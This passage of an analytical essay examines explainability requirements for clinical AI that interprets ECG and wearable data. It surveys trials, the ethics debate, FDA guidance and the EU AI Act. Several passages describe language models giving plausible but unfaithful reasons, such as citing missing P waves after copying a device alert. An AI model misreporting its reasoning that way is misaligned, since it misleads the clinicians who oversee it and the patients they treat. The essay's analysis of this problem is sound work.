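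Intensive-care simulations come closer to real decisions about monitored patients. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for six simulated patients, then saw the AI's recommendation. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). That figure measures the influence of the advice as a whole and does not isolate the effect of any explanation. The advice also did not come from a language model interpreting data from a watch.

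Spitzer and colleagues' trial most closely matches the language model's role because it compared step-by-step reasons with a nearly bare answer and counted right and wrong decisions. Its radiologists could see the scans and had been trained to read them, yet they followed about three in ten of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasons. A family doctor who receives a written summary of a month of sleep and pulse data may have no raw recording to check and little training in reading one, so she could well catch fewer errors than the radiologists did.

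## Should explanations be required, or is testing enough?

Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably improve clinicians' decisions, but many ethicists and doctors want them for other reasons, such as letting a clinician dispute an answer or a patient understand one. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued over whether clinical AI has to be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

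The review names Luciano Floridi and Alex John London as the figureheads of the two sides. Floridi wants explicability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, beside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. London (2019) puts accuracy first and argues that evidence-based medicine already does the same. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam side with London in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), arguing that explanations of individual cases can give false assurance and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to make models safe.

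### When the doctor and the model disagree

Doctors most need a model's reasons when it contradicts them. One author quoted in the review says that a doctor may then be in a "rationally irresolvable situation" if the model is a black box, meaning that nobody can follow its reasons.

Test results give a clinician some basis for deciding whether to defer to a model that disagrees with her. Suppose the model is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, she is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. The model is right and she is wrong in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%, so the model is right in about 61% of their disagreements. If she always defers, she will be wrong in nearly four of every ten disagreements, and she can't identify which ones from the accuracy figures. A reason such as "the QRS complex lasts 136 milliseconds" might help her identify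 them if she can measure the complex herself.

Blackman and Veerapen doubt that doctors use explanations this well, and cite evidence that doctors struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. They also argue that a doctor doesn't need the model's explanation to discuss a recommended treatment with a patient. If she has other relevant knowledge, she can weigh the recommendation against it and explain her own decision, and without such knowledge she can't judge the model's explanation either. Their argument leaves out a common case, the family doctor who can't interpret a whole ECG but can check one interval the model has marked.

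Opponents of requiring explanations also point out that informed consent has never depended on knowing how a treatment works, only on knowing its risks and benefits. Doctors already treat idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and reach some diagnoses by ruling out everything else. Supporters reply that patients keep some dignity when they learn how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis, and that they need to know the reasons for a decision to appeal it. Blackman and Veerapen say many of these arguments wrongly assume that the model decides alone. If a doctor makes the decision, the patient can question her. But a doctor who accepted the model's reading because she couldn't interpret the recording can only pass on the model's reasons.

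### What would a requirement cost?

London warns that any preference for less accurate models puts patients at risk. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work the review also covers, denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate. Blackman and Veerapen answer her with a mathematical argument. If *M* is the set of all possible models for a task, *E* is the subset that people can understand, and *P* is performance, then

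max *P*(*m*) over *E* ≤ max *P*(*m*) over *M*

The best explainable model can't perform better than the best model of any kind, but it may perform just as well, and a hospital chooses only among the few models on sale. Nearly every language model can write reasons for its answers, so a rule that only requires reasons would exclude almost none of them. The limit on performance matters much more if the reasons must be faithful to how the model reached its answer, because far fewer models might qualify.

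Mesinovic and colleagues think the trade-off between performance and explainability need not apply to language models, because methods that make a model explore several lines of reasoning can both improve its performance and show its steps. The evidence is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning slightly helped GPT-4 with radiology cases but lowered most models' scores on clinical text.

### Lithium, and a model that detects a hum

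Those who side with London often compare black-box models with drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder and metformin for diabetes because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. A critic in the review replies that a doctor at least knows her own reasons for prescribing lithium, and would hesitate if her patient were very different from the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with a model's training data in the same way. This is possible only if the developer describes the data.

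The comparison is also weaker because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's performance depends on local equipment. The review cites an eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Language models also change through new versions and fine-tuning, which Mesinovic and colleagues warn complicate regulation. A hospital may therefore be using a different model from the one that passed the test.

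Suppose the ECG machine in a hospital's emergency department leaves a faint electrical hum in each recording. The hospital uses this machine for 90% of patients who are having a heart attack and 10% of other patients. A model that detects only the hum will find 90% of the heart attacks and correctly clear 90% of the other patients. Testing the model on new patients at the same hospital will give the same result. But it will diagnose a heart attack in every patient at a hospital where all the machines leave the hum, and miss every heart attack at a hospital where none of them do.

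Requiring explanations might not reveal that this model relies on the hum. The hum runs through the whole trace, so a heat map has no particular spot to mark, and a language model could simply write "ST elevation in V2 to V4". A cardiologist would reject that sentence for a patient with a normal trace but accept it for a patient who really is having a heart attack. Testing at a second hospital would expose the problem unless that hospital uses its machines in the same way. The surest method is to add the hum to normal recordings and count how many diagnoses change. This perturbation test does explain the model's behaviour, but the developer can run it before any clinician uses the model.

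Another case from the review is harder for supporters of testing alone to answer. A model learned that asthma protected patients with pneumonia, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively in intensive care. Testing the model at a second hospital with the same policy would have confirmed the pattern. London replies that even a simple model would have learned the true risk if its data had included the treatments. That is probably right, but someone first has to notice that the treatments are missing, which is much easier when people can see that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk.

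### Should the requirement depend on the use?

Mesinovic and colleagues insist on explainability as well as performance, and would require more of it as clinical risk rises. For paperwork such as discharge summaries, they ask only for basic traceability. Patient education needs explanations suited to the reader's literacy. Decision support for clinicians needs step-by-step reasons checked against guidelines, and autonomous triage needs "full transparency", auditability and an explanation of risk that changes with the situation.

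This seems more sensible than one rule for every system, but neither test case fits it well. Lithium is a high-risk drug because a harmful dose is not far above an effective one. Doctors manage this by measuring the level in the patient's blood, and a fuller explanation of how lithium works would not replace the measurement. The model that detects the hum could meet the requirement for decision support by writing fluent steps and citing a real guideline on ST elevation.

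One proposed check, the "faithfulness metric" that Mesinovic and colleagues describe, has the same weakness. It tests whether a model's explanation for recommending a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. Agreement makes the explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its recommendation. For a model that reads signals, a requirement based on how it is used would have to specify perturbation tests as well as how much explanation the model must give.

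### The FDA's rule for software that supports clinicians

In 2016, the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets this exclusion. The guidance itself is not binding. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an ECG machine.
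2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A language model that interprets ECGs fails the first criterion however well it explains its output. In the current version of its guidance, dated 29 January, the FDA (2026) treats an ECG waveform as a pattern. Even five consecutive RR intervals count as a pattern, so software that uses them to flag a possible irregular rhythm and recommend further tests is a device. The fourth criterion has no practical effect on such a model, because it is a condition for avoiding device regulation and the guidance does not impose it on devices.

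The boundary is less clear for watch data. One of the FDA's examples of software that can avoid device regulation uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to list follow-up options. The software must show how the patient compares with similar people and flag limitations such as days with no step count. Another example predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood oxygen and other wearable readings. The FDA considers this software a device because its output is specific and time-critical, but does not say that it fails the first criterion. A language model given daily averages as text may therefore meet that criterion when a model given the full signal does not, although averaging can hide an irregular rhythm.

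The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs, describing the method and its validation in plain language, and telling the clinician about missing or corrupted data. The agency thinks clinicians can't independently review a recommendation in an emergency, because they have too little time and are more prone to automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't specified which decisions are time-critical.

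One FDA example comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. A program that uses a patient's records to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, partly because the clinician can't find out which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. Listing variables that didn't influence them would not fix this. But the FDA doesn't say how a developer should show that a list is accurate, and a language model could easily write a convincing false one.

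### Wellness products and the reasons they can't give

Many watches and rings come under a separate policy for low-risk wellness products, which the FDA revised on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the agency insisted in mid-2025 that products which estimate blood pressure are medical devices, but they can now come under the wellness policy if their purpose is strictly wellness and they meet other conditions. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the policy also covers estimates of blood oxygen, blood glucose and heart-rate variability, as long as the product poses no safety risk and doesn't substitute for an authorised medical device.

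The policy can limit what a product explains. A notification may suggest seeing a professional, but only if it mentions no specific disease or diagnostic threshold (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A watch notification could recommend talking to a doctor about recent readings, but it could not mention that the readings suggest atrial fibrillation. This restriction protects people from amateur diagnoses, but it also removes the part of the message that a doctor could check.

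Developers must validate what these products output, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. But Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* stresses that coverage by the general wellness policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* includes wellness chatbots among the technologies for which the rules had become unclear, and says the 2026 update only partly clarified them.

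### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to draft guidelines quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a medical AI system is generally high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III of the Act lists further high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and the pricing of life and health insurance, where an insurer might want to use watch data.

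Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission can also limit particular duties where medical-device law gives equivalent protection.

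When the duties begin, *Article 13* of the Commission's consolidated text will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A developer whose model offers no explanations could argue that this last item doesn't apply, but the output would still have to be interpretable.

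*Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias. In *Fool Me Once?*, the chest X-ray experiment, written reasons increased agreement with the model, which suggests that awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

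*Article 86* gives patients a narrow right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effects harmful. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital's ECG model is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a patient who doubts its diagnosis would generally have no claim under this article. An insurer's customer or a patient whom a triage system gave low priority might have one.

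The starting date of this right is unclear. The July regulation postponed the main parts of Chapter III, and that delay does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed parts include the classification rules for Annex III.

### Does any rule require the explanation to be true?

| Rule | What it asks for | Must the cited finding be in the recording? | Must the stated reason be the model's real one? |
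|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, fourth criterion | Inputs, method, validation and key variables | Not stated | Implied by one example, with no test |
| FDA wellness policy | Validated outputs, with no duty to give reasons | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpretable output and "correct" instructions | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who can interpret and override the output | Not stated | Not stated |
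| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not stated | Not stated |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions that come with a system to be correct, but it doesn't apply that requirement to the reasons the system gives for each patient. Article 86 presumably bars a deployer from lying about whether it used AI, but a truthful account of the system's role can still leave out what determined its answer.

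The model described earlier, which copies a device's "possible AFib" alert and then writes about missing P waves, counts as a medical device in the United States, so the FDA's fourth criterion does not apply to it. In the EU, from August 2028, a lawyer could argue under Article 14 that nobody can "correctly interpret" an output that comes with false reasons. That seems a fair reading, but the article includes no method for detecting false reasons.

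The EU could still fill this gap without changing the Act. The technical standards for complying with it are late, which is one reason for the postponement, and the Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. Either could include instructions for developers to test their models with planted false alerts and report the results.
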